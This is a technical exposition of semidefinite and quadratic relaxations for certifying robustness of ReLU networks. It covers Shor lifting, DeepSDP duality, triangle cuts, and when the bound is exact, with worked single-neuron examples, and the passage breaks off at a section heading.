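# Semidefinite and quadratic relaxations for verifying ReLU networks: which constraints matter and when the bound is exact

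## How a ReLU network becomes a semidefinite program

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every resulting number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neural network verification means proving that such a network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, as opposed to testing it on a sample.

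Much of the interest in verification comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Defences that seemed to work against known attacks have tended to fail against new ones. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) mentions seven defences from a single conference that one group of attackers broke. A proof that covers every allowed change would end this cycle, at least for that kind of change.

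One way to get such a proof is to write the network as quadratic constraints and relax them to a semidefinite program (SDP). The unknown in an SDP is a symmetric matrix P with no negative eigenvalues (a positive semidefinite matrix, written P ⪰ 0), and the objective and other constraints are linear in its entries. SDPs are convex, so solvers can approximate the global optimum in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do for the original problem.

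### The verification problem

Write x for the input, z for a pre-activation (the number entering a ReLU) and v for the number leaving it. A network with L hidden layers then computes

```
v⁰ = x
zᵏ = Wᵏ vᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ,    vᵏ = max(0, zᵏ)      for k = 1, …, L
```

and applies a last linear map to vᴸ. The verification problem asks for the largest value of a linear function c·vᴸ over all inputs x in a given set. Two sets come up most often. A box, l ≤ x ≤ u, describes an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε. A ball, ‖x − x̄‖₂ ≤ ε, limits the total size of the change around a clean input x̄.

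For a classifier, c·vᴸ (plus a constant, omitted here) is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. If its maximum over the input set is negative for every wrong class, no input in the set changes the label. This normally requires solving one problem per wrong class, but *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) uses binary variables to combine them into one. Many papers instead minimise the margin of the right class, which only flips the signs.

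Finding the true maximum, f*, is NP-hard, so practical methods usually solve a relaxation, which maximises the same function over a larger and more convenient set. The relaxed optimum is at least f*, so a negative relaxed bound proves robustness. A positive bound is inconclusive, because either an adversarial input exists or the bound is too loose, and the user can't tell which from the bound alone. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, treats this ambiguity as the main weakness of conservative certificates. On one four-layer digit classifier, Raghunathan and colleagues found errors on 9% of test images by running an attack, while their SDP failed to certify 18%, leaving roughly 9% undecided.

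### The ReLU as three constraints

The step that makes the SDP possible is elementary. The equation v = max(0, z) holds exactly when

```
v ≥ 0,     v ≥ z,     v(v − z) = 0.
```

The third condition, the complementarity constraint, forces v to be either 0 or z, and the two inequalities require it to be the larger of the two, so the three conditions represent the ReLU exactly. Only the complementarity constraint is nonconvex, because its solutions in the (z, v) plane form two crossing lines.

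The input set needs a quadratic form too. For a ball this is immediate: ‖x − x̄‖² ≤ ε². For a box, each coordinate satisfies l ≤ x ≤ u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or

```
x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.
```

The quadratic inequality describes the same interval as the two linear ones. The next step replaces x² with a separate variable, which the quadratic inequality bounds from above and the linear ones would not.

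Putting the pieces together gives a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP):

```
maximise    c·vᴸ
subject to  vᵢ ≥ 0,  vᵢ ≥ zᵢ,  vᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) = 0       for every hidden neuron i
            xⱼ² ≤ (lⱼ + uⱼ)xⱼ − lⱼuⱼ                  for every input j
```

Here zᵢ stands for the weighted sum that feeds neuron i, so the complementarity constraint contains products of neurons in neighbouring layers. The optimal value of this QCQP is f*. Raghunathan and colleagues also add hidden-layer bounds, which apply the same quadratic interval constraint to the hidden outputs. They compute the limits beforehand by propagating the input intervals through the network.

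### Lifting, and the condition that has to go

Collect the constant 1 and all the variables in one vector, w = (1, x, v¹, …, vᴸ), and form the matrix P = wwᵀ. Its first row contains the variables themselves. The remaining entries contain all their pairwise products. Every constraint in the QCQP has degree at most two, so each becomes linear in the entries of P. The complementarity constraint for neuron i, for instance, turns into

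```
P[vᵢvᵢ] − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ P[vᵢvⱼ] − bᵢ P[vᵢ] = 0,
```

where P[·] picks out the entry that stands for the product in brackets and j runs over the previous layer.

So far this is only a change of notation. The difficulty now lies in requiring P to be the outer product of a vector that starts with 1, which is equivalent to three conditions: the top-left entry of P equals 1, P is positive semidefinite, and P has rank 1. Only the rank condition is nonconvex, and dropping it leaves an SDP whose optimum is at least f*. This method works for any QCQP and is called Shor's relaxation. Applied to the QCQP above, with hidden-layer bounds, it gives the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, called the "basic SDP" from here on.

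With a single neuron whose pre-activation z lies in [l, u], the whole matrix fits on the page:

```
        | 1  z  v |
    P = | z  Z  Y |        Z stands for z²,  Y for zv,  V for v²
        | v  Y  V |

maximise    v
subject to  v ≥ 0,   v ≥ z,   V = Y,
            Z ≤ (l + u)z − lu,
            P ⪰ 0
```

If P has rank 1, then Z = z², Y = zv and V = v², so the constraint V = Y is again the complementarity constraint v² = zv. Without the rank condition, positive semidefiniteness guarantees only that Z ≥ z², V ≥ v², Y² ≤ ZV and det P ≥ 0.

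On the interval [−1, 1], a ReLU has the input-output pairs z = −1, v = 0 and z = 1, v = 1. The average of their two lifted matrices satisfies every constraint of the SDP, and its first row is (1, 0, ½). The relaxation therefore allows v = ½ at z = 0, where a real ReLU outputs 0. Averages like this one don't loosen the bound, because the objective is linear in P and its value at an average can't exceed its largest value at the matrices being averaged. The bound can exceed f* only if the SDP also allows matrices that are not averages of genuine ones.

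### Gram vectors

The looseness is easier to see when P is written as a table of inner products. Because P is positive semidefinite, each row has a corresponding vector, called a Gram vector, and each entry of P is the inner product of the vectors for its row and column. One neuron has three Gram vectors: **e** for the constant 1, **z** for the pre-activation and **v** for the output. The numbers z and v in the first row are the projections of **z** and **v** onto **e**, which has length 1.

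Raghunathan and colleagues read the constraints as geometry. The input constraint confines **z** to a ball centred at ½(l + u)**e** with radius ½(u − l). The complementarity constraint makes **v** perpendicular to **v** − **z**, and because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, this puts **v** on the sphere that has the segment from the origin to **z** as a diameter. The linear constraints keep the part of that sphere whose projection onto **e** is at least max(0, z). (Zhang writes the complementarity constraint as an inequality, v(v − z) ≤ 0, which is equivalent in the QCQP. It gives the solid ball in place of its surface, and the linear constraints cut a spherical cap out of it.)

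If **z** and **v** both lie on the line through **e**, each is a number times **e**, their inner products are products of those numbers, and the numbers satisfy the QCQP. The same holds for a network of any size. If all the Gram vectors of an optimal SDP solution lie on one line, which happens exactly when P has rank 1, the solution describes a real run of the network that attains the bound. The relaxation is then exact, and the projections of the input vectors onto **e** give the worst input. Conversely, if the bound equals f*, lifting a true worst case produces a rank-1 optimal solution.

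Definitions of tightness differ between papers. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, call the relaxation tight when its optimal value equals that of the QCQP, which they identify with the existence of a rank-1 solution. Zhang also requires the rank-1 solution to be unique, because interior-point methods, the standard solvers for SDPs, converge to an optimal solution of the highest available rank. They therefore return a rank-1 matrix only when no other optimal solution exists. Extracting the adversarial input from the solver's output requires this uniqueness. For the bound itself, equal optimal values are enough, and "tight" and "exact" are used in that sense below.

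The geometry also suggests how to tighten a loose relaxation. The highest point of the sphere has projection ½(z + ‖**z**‖) onto **e**. If **z** points along **e**, this equals z, the correct output. If **z** has the same projection but leans away from **e**, it must be longer, so the sphere is bigger and **v** can rise above the correct value. Limiting ‖**z**‖², the matrix entry for z², therefore tends to help. Raghunathan and colleagues argued for adding hidden-layer bounds for this reason, since each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

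### DeepSDP, the same problem from the dual side

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, used control theory to derive a closely related SDP. The unknowns in their method, DeepSDP, are one multiplier for each constraint and a number d, the bound to be proved, instead of a lifted matrix.

The idea is to look for a certificate of the following form. Choose γⱼ ≥ 0 for each input constraint, ηᵢ ≥ 0 for vᵢ ≥ 0, νᵢ ≥ 0 for vᵢ ≥ zᵢ, and μᵢ of either sign for the complementarity constraint, so that

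```
d − c·vᴸ − Σ γⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) − Σ ηᵢvᵢ − Σ νᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) − Σ μᵢvᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)  ≥  0
```

for all real values of x and v, including values that no run of the network could produce. On a real run the first three sums are nonnegative and the last is zero. What remains is c·vᴸ ≤ d, which is the desired guarantee. Checking a polynomial inequality over all real numbers is hard in general but easy for a quadratic. The left-hand side equals wᵀMw for a symmetric matrix M whose entries depend linearly on d and the multipliers, and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when M ⪰ 0. Minimising d subject to M ⪰ 0 is again an SDP. Control theorists know this way of combining quadratic constraints as the S-procedure.

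A single neuron on [−1, 1] shows what a certificate looks like. With γ = ½, μ = 1, the other two multipliers at zero and d = 1, the inequality rests on the identity

```
1 − v = ½(1 − z²) + v(z − v) + ½(1 − v)² + ½(z − v)².
```

The first term on the right is nonnegative because z lies in the interval, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the other two are squares, so v ≤ 1. The input z = 1 attains this value, so the bound is exact.

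Fazlyab and colleagues write M as a sum of three matrices, for the input set, the activations and the output property, so that one can be changed without the others. A box needs one multiplier per coordinate, a ball or ellipsoid needs one in total, and a polytope needs one for each pair of its faces. If a preliminary calculation shows that a neuron is always active on the input set, v ≥ z holds with equality and its multiplier ν may take either sign, which enlarges the set of multipliers the optimiser can choose from. Their companion paper, *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), applies the same framework to a random input, using as the input set an ellipsoid that contains the input with a chosen probability. The full version of DeepSDP also has multipliers for slope constraints, which are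 inequalities that link pairs of neurons and have no counterpart in the basic SDP.

How does this relate to lifting? Azuma and colleagues spell out that DeepSDP is the Lagrangian dual of the SDP relaxation of the QCQP, provided both sides use the same list of constraints. One half of the relation takes a line to check. If P is feasible for the lifted problem and M is feasible for DeepSDP, both are positive semidefinite, so the sum of the products of their corresponding entries is nonnegative. Written out, this says that d is at least the value of the lifted objective at P. So

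```
f*  ≤  optimum of the lifted SDP  ≤  d
```

for any feasible choice of multipliers. A solver that stops early on the dual side still hands back a valid bound, as long as its multipliers are really feasible.

The second inequality may be strict even at the optimum. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, give the usual sufficient condition for equality: if both problems are strictly feasible, meaning that each has a feasible point whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues, then both attain their optima and the two values agree. Azuma and colleagues instead assume that both problems have optimal solutions and that the set of dual optimal solutions is bounded. Under either condition, a proof that the lifted SDP is exact also shows that DeepSDP is exact. The conditions also matter for computation,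 because a primal-dual solver detects an optimum when the gap between the two values approaches zero. Ueda and colleagues find that strict feasibility tends to fail as networks get deeper.

### Linear relaxations on one side, exact search on the other

The main cheaper alternative drops the complementarity constraint and puts a straight line in its place. For a neuron with pre-activation in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the triangle cut is

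```
v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).
```

Together with v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, this linear upper bound on v describes a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on that interval. The result is a linear program (LP). No convex relaxation of a single neuron in isolation can be tighter, and Raghunathan and colleagues observe that the triangle is tighter than their SDP in this case.

The SDP gains its advantage over the LP when neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues give the example of maximising v₁ + v₂ where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie in [−ε, ε]. The true maximum is 2ε. The LP gives each neuron its own triangle, so setting x₁ = ε and x₂ = 0 lets both outputs reach 1.5ε, for a total of 3ε. In the SDP, the Gram vectors of z₁ and z₂ are the sum and difference of the same two vectors, so by the parallelogram law their squared lengths add up to at most 4ε².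 The two vectors therefore can't both reach their maximum length at once, and the bound is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. The gap between the LP and SDP bounds grows with the size of the layer. For a layer of m neurons on d inputs with random ±1 weights, an all-ones objective and inputs in [−1, 1], Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the LP bound is at least md/2, while with high probability the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

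At the other end, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives each undecided neuron a binary variable that records whether it is active, then searches the combinations for the exact maximum. Fazlyab and colleagues compared all of these methods on random networks with ten inputs. With two hidden layers, the exact maximum averaged 2.04, against bounds of 2.52 from DeepSDP, 2.74 from the basic SDP and 7.62 from the LP. With five hidden layers, the bounds were 218.8, 266.3 and 3,004.9, respectively, but the comparison gives no exact maximum, so how far 218.8 is above it is unknown. The difference between DeepSDP and the basic SDP must come from their different constraints or from solver error. Duality alone can't explain it, since a dual with the same constraints would give the same value whenever strong duality holds.

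The LP takes the least computation of the three. In the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, it took about 5 minutes per image, while their SDP took about 25. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) say that the computation per interior-point iteration grows with the cube of the matrix dimension, which is proportional to the number of neurons. MILP takes exponential time in the worst case, and in the comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues its average running time rose from 0.04 seconds with one hidden layer to 26 seconds with two.

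### Two meanings of "redundant"

The computation needed to solve an SDP grows quickly with its size, so it helps to remove redundant constraints. This is safe if they are redundant in the SDP itself, but removing constraints that are redundant only in the original quadratic problem can loosen the bound.

A constraint is redundant in the QCQP if every forward pass from the input set satisfies it. The triangle cut, the slope constraints and correctly computed hidden-layer bounds are redundant in this sense because they follow from the three ReLU conditions and the input set, so adding or deleting them does not change f*. But deleting them can still loosen the SDP bound. A constraint is redundant in the relaxation if deleting it leaves the optimal value of the SDP unchanged, and only then can it be removed without loss.

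A constraint that is redundant in the QCQP can still tighten the SDP relaxation, because deductions that work for numbers can fail for Gram vectors. For numbers, v(v − z) = 0 implies that v is 0 or z, but the corresponding vector condition, that **v** is perpendicular to **v** − **z**, allows **v** to be anywhere on a sphere. The triangle cut is one such constraint. On the interval [−1, 3], the one-neuron SDP allows outputs up to about 0.87 at z = 0, and adding the triangle cut lowers that limit to 0.75.

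Hidden-layer bounds have a much larger effect. When Raghunathan and colleagues left them out, their SDP produced what they call vacuous certificates, with guaranteed error rates above 90%. With the bounds included, the guaranteed error rate for the four-layer classifier was 18%. Other implied constraints seem to add nothing. An n-dimensional box satisfies 2n² − n quadratic inequalities formed by multiplying pairs of its bounds, and Fazlyab and colleagues report that using all of them gave no tighter result than using only the n that describe the box exactly. They observed this in numerical experiments, and it would take a proof to show that the extra inequalities can be dropped for every network. Boyer and colleagues instead add triangle cuts and products of linear inequalities to the SDP, because these constraints are redundant in the QCQP but not in the SDP.

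Adding a valid constraint, one that every real run of the network satisfies, never loosens the bound. It can shrink the relaxation's feasible set but can't cut off the true worst case, so the new optimum lies between f* and the old one. If the old relaxation was exact, the new one is too. Azuma and colleagues prove that DeepSDP is tight, under certain conditions, without slope constraints, and use this argument to extend the result to the version that has them. A proof of exactness that relies on an extra constraint doesn't show that the SDP is exact without it.

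All of this concerns the true optimum of the SDP, which a solver only approximates. Ueda and colleagues nearly contradict Raghunathan and colleagues on the hidden-layer bounds, arguing that these constraints bring no benefit and damage strict feasibility. A constraint that can't loosen the bound in theory may still make the bound harder for a solver to find.

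## One neuron worked by hand

The largest output of a single ReLU neuron over l ≤ z ≤ u is max(u, 0), so no relaxation is needed to find it. The SDP for one neuron also has a closed-form solution, and comparing it with the exact answer shows what each constraint contributes and where the relaxation is loose.

The problem is the one-neuron SDP set out above, which maximises v, with Z, Y and V standing for z², zv and v².

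### A formula for the largest output

Complementarity again means that **v** lies on the sphere with centre ½**z** and radius ½‖**z**‖. The point on this sphere farthest in the direction **e** is ½**z** + ½‖**z**‖**e**, and its component along **e** is ½(z + ‖**z**‖).

This closely resembles the ReLU, which equals ½(z + |z|), except that the length of the vector **z** replaces the absolute value of its component along **e**. All the looseness comes from the difference between the two. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its relaxation directly on the identity ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|), with a separate variable for |z| whose square may not exceed Z.

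The input constraint limits the length, since ‖**z**‖² = Z ≤ (l + u)z − lu. Substituting this gives the largest output that the SDP permits at a given z:

```
g(z) = ½( z + √((l + u)z − lu) ),        l ≤ z ≤ u
```

Together, Z ≥ z² and the input constraint imply (z − l)(z − u) ≤ 0, so z must lie between l and u. At each such z, the SDP allows every output from the correct value, ReLU(z), up to g(z).

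Removing the constraints one at a time shows what each of them does:

- Without complementarity, nothing limits V from above, and v can be arbitrarily large.
- With the linear constraints l ≤ z ≤ u in place of the quadratic input constraint, Z has no upper limit, so the sphere can grow without bound and v with it.
- Without v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, the upper bound stays the same, because the top of the sphere satisfies both anyway.

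The two inequalities matter when the objective gives v a negative weight, because the SDP then minimizes the output. Without them, the smallest output at a given z would be the bottom of the sphere, ½(z − ‖**z**‖), which goes down to −1 on [−1, 1]. With them, it is max(0, l), the correct value. So for one neuron, the only possible error in the SDP is that it allows outputs that are too large.

### The SDP against the triangle cut

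At z = l the square root in g equals |l|, so g(l) = max(0, l). Likewise, g(u) = max(0, u), so the SDP is exact at both ends of the interval. In between, g is concave because it is the sum of a linear function and the square root of a linear function. The triangle cut is the chord between the same two endpoints, and a concave curve never lies below its chord. So for one neuron with one input, the SDP is never tighter than the triangle.

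The SDP bound and the triangle cut agree over the whole interval only if the square root doesn't depend on z, which means l = −u. On [−1, 1], both give v ≤ ½(z + 1). On [−1, 3] at z = 1, the SDP gives an upper bound of ½(1 + √5) ≈ 1.618, while the triangle cut gives 1.5. Raghunathan and colleagues state that the LP is tighter for a single unit, which is right except when l = −u, where the two bounds are equal.

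A gap in the middle of the interval does not affect the bound if the objective is v alone and its maximum is at z = u. In a larger network, the objective may also depend on z, for instance through a neighbouring neuron that is always active and outputs z. For the objective v − ¾z on [−1, 3], the true maximum is 0.75, at both ends of the interval. The triangle relaxation also gives 0.75, but the SDP gives 0.875, at z = ½.

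The triangle loses this advantage when the neuron has several inputs. Let z = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the real output is 1, but the triangle cut permits 1.5 because the pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2]. In the SDP, x₁ is at the end of its interval, which forces its Gram vector to equal **e**. The Gram vector of x₂ can have length 1 at a right angle to **e**, so the sum of the two vectors has length √2 and the output can reach ½(1 + √2), or about 1.207. The SDP is tighter here because it limits each input separately, whereas the triangle cut depends only on their sum. The same calculation for each of two neurons gives the bound of 2.41ε in the example of Raghunathan and colleagues.

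Neither relaxation is the best possible for this neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and output a ReLU neuron can produce when its inputs lie in a box. For this neuron, the upper bounds reduce to v ≤ 1 + x₁ and v ≤ 1 + x₂, which give the correct value of 1. Averaging these two inequalities gives the triangle cut. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although finding one that a given point violates takes linear time.

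### When the bound equals the true maximum

Back to one input and the objective v. The SDP bound is the largest value of g on the interval. Write m = ½(l + u) for the midpoint and r = ½(u − l) for the half-width, so that lu = m² − r². The slope of g is

```
g′(z) = ½( 1 + m / √(2mz − lu) )
```

If m ≥ 0, the slope is positive, g is largest at z = u, and the bound is exact. If m is negative, two effects compete. Lowering z below u reduces the component of **z** along **e**, but it also raises the limit on the length of **z**. The slope is zero where the square root equals |m|, which happens at

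```
z* = m + r²/(2|m|)
```

If z* lies at or beyond u, g rises all the way to u and the bound is still exact. If z* lies inside the interval, which requires r < 2|m|, the largest value is

```
g(z*) = ½(z* + |m|) = r²/(4|m|)
```

For u ≥ 0, **the SDP bound equals the true maximum u exactly when l ≥ −3u.** For lower l, the bound exceeds u by (l + 3u)²/(8|l + u|). The 2025 theorem by Azuma and colleagues for one neuron in DeepSDP assumes m ≥ 0, or equivalently l ≥ −u, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

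| Interval for z | True maximum | SDP bound | z at the SDP optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| [−3, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [−4, 1] | 1 | 1.042 | 0.583 |
| [−5, 1] | 1 | 1.125 | 0.25 |
| [−21, 1] | 1 | 3.025 | −3.95 |
| [−4, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| [−3, −1] | 0 | 0.125 | −1.75 |

The error is small just past the threshold but has no upper limit. With u fixed at 1, the bound grows roughly like |l|/8 as l becomes more negative. On [−21, 1], the bound is three times the true value. The SDP reaches this bound at a z for which a real neuron would output 0.

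### The interval [−5, 1] in full

The case l = −5, u = 1 is a convenient one to check, because every number is a short decimal. Here m = −2 and r = 3, so the bound is 9/8 = 1.125, at z = 0.25. The optimal matrix is

```
        | 1      0.25   1.125 |
    P = | 0.25   4      2.25  |
        | 1.125  2.25   2.25  |
```

It satisfies every constraint:

- The output v = 1.125 is at least 0 and at least z = 0.25.
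- Complementarity holds, since V and Y are both 2.25.
- The input constraint is Z ≤ −4z + 5. Its right-hand side is −1 + 5 = 4, which is exactly Z.
- The matrix is positive semidefinite, because it contains the inner products of three actual vectors in the plane: **e** = (1, 0), **z** ≈ (0.25, 1.984) and **v** = **e** + ½**z** ≈ (1.125, 0.992).

By the last relation, the third row of the matrix is the first row plus half the second. The first two rows are not multiples of each other, so the matrix has rank 2. It is the only optimal solution, because g has a single peak and the sphere has a single highest point. The SDP therefore has no rank-1 optimal solution, and the bound can't be exact.

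Could a better choice of multipliers in DeepSDP rescue it? The answer is no, since any valid multipliers give a bound that is at least the value of this feasible matrix. The best ones match it exactly:

```
9/8 − v = ⅛(z + 5)(1 − z) + ½v(z − v) + ½(v − 1 − ½z)²
```

The first term on the right is nonnegative on the interval, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the third is a square, so the identity proves v ≤ 1.125 for every input in the interval. The matrix P above attains this bound, so the lifted SDP and DeepSDP both give 1.125.

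### Two redundant constraints that close the gap

The triangle cut for this neuron is v ≤ (z + 5)/6. At z = 0.25, it limits the output to at most 0.875, so it rules out the matrix above. Since z is at most 1, the cut lowers the bound to 1.

A hidden-layer bound also works. The output lies between 0 and u, and in quadratic form this is v² ≤ uv, or V ≤ uv after lifting. The matrix above has V = 2.25 and uv = 1.125, so it violates this constraint. Positive semidefiniteness requires V ≥ v², and v² ≤ V ≤ v gives v ≤ 1. As a certificate, this takes one line:

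```
1 − v = v(1 − v) + (1 − v)²
```

Both constraints are redundant in the QCQP, but adding either one to the SDP lowers its optimum from 1.125 to 1. Chiu and colleagues likewise observe, for their own relaxation, that the exact quadratic constraint makes the linear upper bound redundant, but that keeping the bound can make the SDP strictly tighter.

Are the two constraints interchangeable? For one neuron, that depends on which way the interval leans. The part of the inner-product table at right angles to **e** must satisfy the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

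```
(Y − zv)² ≤ (Z − z²)(V − v²)
```

With Z at its limit, Z − z² equals (u − z)(z − l). If the hidden-layer bound is active, then V = Y = uv, and the inequality simplifies to

```
v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
```

which is precisely the triangle cut. The hidden-layer bound is active when it cuts off the top of the sphere, where V = ‖**z**‖v, and this requires ‖**z**‖ > u. Inside the interval, that is possible only if l + u < 0. So when the midpoint is negative, the hidden-layer bound permits exactly the same pairs (z, v) as the triangle cut. When the midpoint is positive, it changes nothing: on [−1, 3] at z = 1 the SDP still permits 1.618, and only the triangle cut reduces this to 1.5.

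The equivalence depends on using 0 as the lower limit. The interval formula printed by Raghunathan and colleagues doesn't clip the limits at zero. With −5 as the lower limit, the constraint becomes v² ≤ 5 − 4v, which still gives v ≤ 1 but at z = 0.25 allows v to reach about 0.97 instead of 0.875.

The bound also depends on which layers have the interval constraint. Raghunathan and colleagues impose it on the input and on every hidden layer except the last, so in a network with one hidden layer their SDP has the gap calculated above. Boyer and colleagues also impose it on the last hidden layer.

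### Neurons that never switch on

If u is negative, the neuron outputs 0 for every permitted input, but the SDP bound r²/(4|m|) is positive whenever the interval has any width. On [−3, −1], with m = −2 and r = 1, the bound is 1/8. The SDP reaches it at z = −1.75, where **z** has length 2 and the top of the sphere is at ½(−1.75 + 2).

The error of an eighth adds up across neurons. A hundred such neurons, each with its own input and a weight of 1 in the objective, would raise the bound by 12.5 while contributing nothing to the real output. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues plot the relaxations for an inactive neuron on [−4, 0] and an active one on [0, 1], and find that the triangle is exact for both but the SDP is exact for neither. On [0, 1], the SDP allows an output of 0.375 at z = 0.25, where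 a real neuron outputs 0.25.

The remedy is to delete inactive neurons before building the SDP. This doesn't change the network's output on the input set, so f* stays the same, but it makes the problem smaller and tightens the relaxation by removing those neurons' spurious contribution to the bound. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) also eliminate the always-active neurons by replacing v with z and moving the resulting linear term into the objective, which leaves only neurons with l < 0 < u.

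Batten and colleagues prove that deleting inactive neurons doesn't change the optimal value if the SDP includes the triangle cuts. For an inactive neuron, the upper line of the triangle is v ≤ 0, which together with v ≥ 0 fixes v at zero. They add that deleting these neurons before solving the basic SDP would implicitly use the cuts.

In networks with several hidden layers, their result also relies on the hidden-layer bounds in the same SDP. The triangle cut fixes the component of **v** along **e** but not the length of **v**. On [−3, −1] at z = −2, the vectors **z** = (−2, 1) and **v** = (0, 1) satisfy complementarity, the input constraint and the cut, so v = 0 but V = 1. If a second ReLU takes this v as its input, the second ReLU's sphere has diameter 1 and its output can reach ½, although the true value is 0. A hidden-layer bound with both limits at zero gives V ≤ 0, which forces **v**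 to be the zero vector and has the same effect on the bound as deletion. Deletion is still better for a solver, because V ≤ 0 forces a zero on the matrix's diagonal, so the matrix can't have only positive eigenvalues and the problem isn't strictly feasible.

Ueda and colleagues delete every neuron whose computed upper limit on output is zero, but they point out that this can miss inactive neurons. The limits come from a fast, incomplete method, which can return a positive upper limit for a neuron that never switches on. Finding every inactive neuron would take a complete verifier, and they consider that almost equivalent to solving the original problem.

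## Proofs that a constraint can be dropped

Deleting an inactive neuron removes its variables along with its constraints. Three other simplifications keep every neuron and remove or weaken individual constraints. Each can be proved in a few lines, but two of them fail when the SDP contains certain other constraints.

### Complementarity as an inequality

In the QCQP, Zhang's inequality v(v − z) ≤ 0 can replace the complementarity constraint v(v − z) = 0 because v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z already imply v(v − z) ≥ 0. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) uses the same inequality. In the SDP, this implication fails because the matrix entry for a product of two nonnegative quantities can be negative, so replacing the equality with the inequality needs a separate proof.

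After lifting, the weaker constraint for neuron i is

```
P[vᵢvᵢ] ≤ P[vᵢzᵢ],
```

where P[vᵢzᵢ] is short for the weighted sum of entries that stands for vᵢzᵢ. Take any feasible matrix for which this inequality is strict, and raise the diagonal entry P[vᵢvᵢ] until the two sides agree. Increasing a diagonal entry keeps a matrix positive semidefinite. The objective doesn't change, because it uses only the first row. **If no other constraint involves the entry for vᵢ², the new matrix is feasible for the original SDP and has the same value, so the two SDPs have the same optimum.** Depth makes no difference to this argument: the next layer's complementarity constraints contain products of vᵢ with neurons of that layer, but never vᵢ² itself.

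The dual gives the same answer. In the DeepSDP certificate, the term −μᵢvᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) contributes μᵢ to the diagonal entry of M for vᵢ. If nothing else contributes to that entry, M ⪰ 0 forces μᵢ ≥ 0, even though the equality constraint allows a multiplier of either sign.

Hidden-layer bounds break this argument, since v² ≤ uv becomes P[vv] ≤ u P[v] and puts a ceiling on the entry that the proof wants to raise. In the dual, a bound with multiplier κ ≥ 0 adds κ to the diagonal, so μ can go down to −κ. A small network shows that the loss can be real. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let v = max(0, x) and y = max(0, v + x), and maximise y − (5/4)v − ½x. (Always-active neurons can carry v and x through to the output.) The true maximum is ½, at x = −1. The SDP with complementarity as an equality and the bound v² ≤ v is exact, by the identity

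```
½ − (y − (5/4)v − ½x) = ¼(1 − x²) + ¾v(1 − v) − ½v(x − v)
                        + y(v + x − y) + (y − ½(v + x) − ½)².
```

The multiplier on v's complementarity constraint is −½. Weakening the constraint to ≤ rules out this certificate, and the bound rises. The Gram vectors **e** = (1, 0), **x** = (0, 1) and **v** = (0.1, 0.3) satisfy every remaining constraint on x and v and let y reach about 0.702, for an objective of about 0.577. Without the hidden-layer bound, both versions give 1.

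In the last hidden layer the weakening is still safe, but for a different reason. There **v** appears in no other neuron's constraints, so we can shrink its component perpendicular to **e** without affecting them. The lifted form of v(v − z) is at most zero when this component has its full length. When the component has length zero, the lifted form equals the ordinary product of v and v − z, which is nonnegative. It is therefore exactly zero at some length between these two, and shrinking the component can only lower P[vv], so the hidden-layer bound still holds. In earlier layers, shrinking the component would also change the next layer's inputs, and the example relies on this.

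Slope constraints cause trouble even with a single hidden layer. Fazlyab and colleagues derive them from the fact that any two points on the graph of a ReLU lie on a line of slope between 0 and 1. For neurons i and j this gives

```
(vᵢ − vⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ − zᵢ + zⱼ) ≤ 0,
```

which contains vᵢ² with a positive coefficient. Take one input x in [−1, 1], two neurons with z₁ = x and z₂ = 2x, and the objective 2v₁ − v₂, which is 0 for every input. With complementarity as an equality, the slope constraint simplifies to −½‖2**v**₁ − **v**₂‖² ≥ 0. This forces **v**₂ = 2**v**₁, and the bound is 0. With complementarity as an inequality, the vectors **x** = (0, 1), **v**₁ = (½, ½) and **v**₂ = (0, 1) are feasible, and the bound is 1. Raising P[v₂v₂] from 1 to 2 would restore complementarity but violate the slope constraint.

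In the dual, for neurons in the same layer, each diagonal entry is the neuron's own complementarity multiplier plus the weights of all its slope constraints. Only this sum has to be nonnegative. Restricting the complementarity multipliers themselves to nonnegative values keeps the ReLU description exact, but it can lose much of the benefit of the slope constraints.

### One hidden layer: each neuron needs only half its constraints

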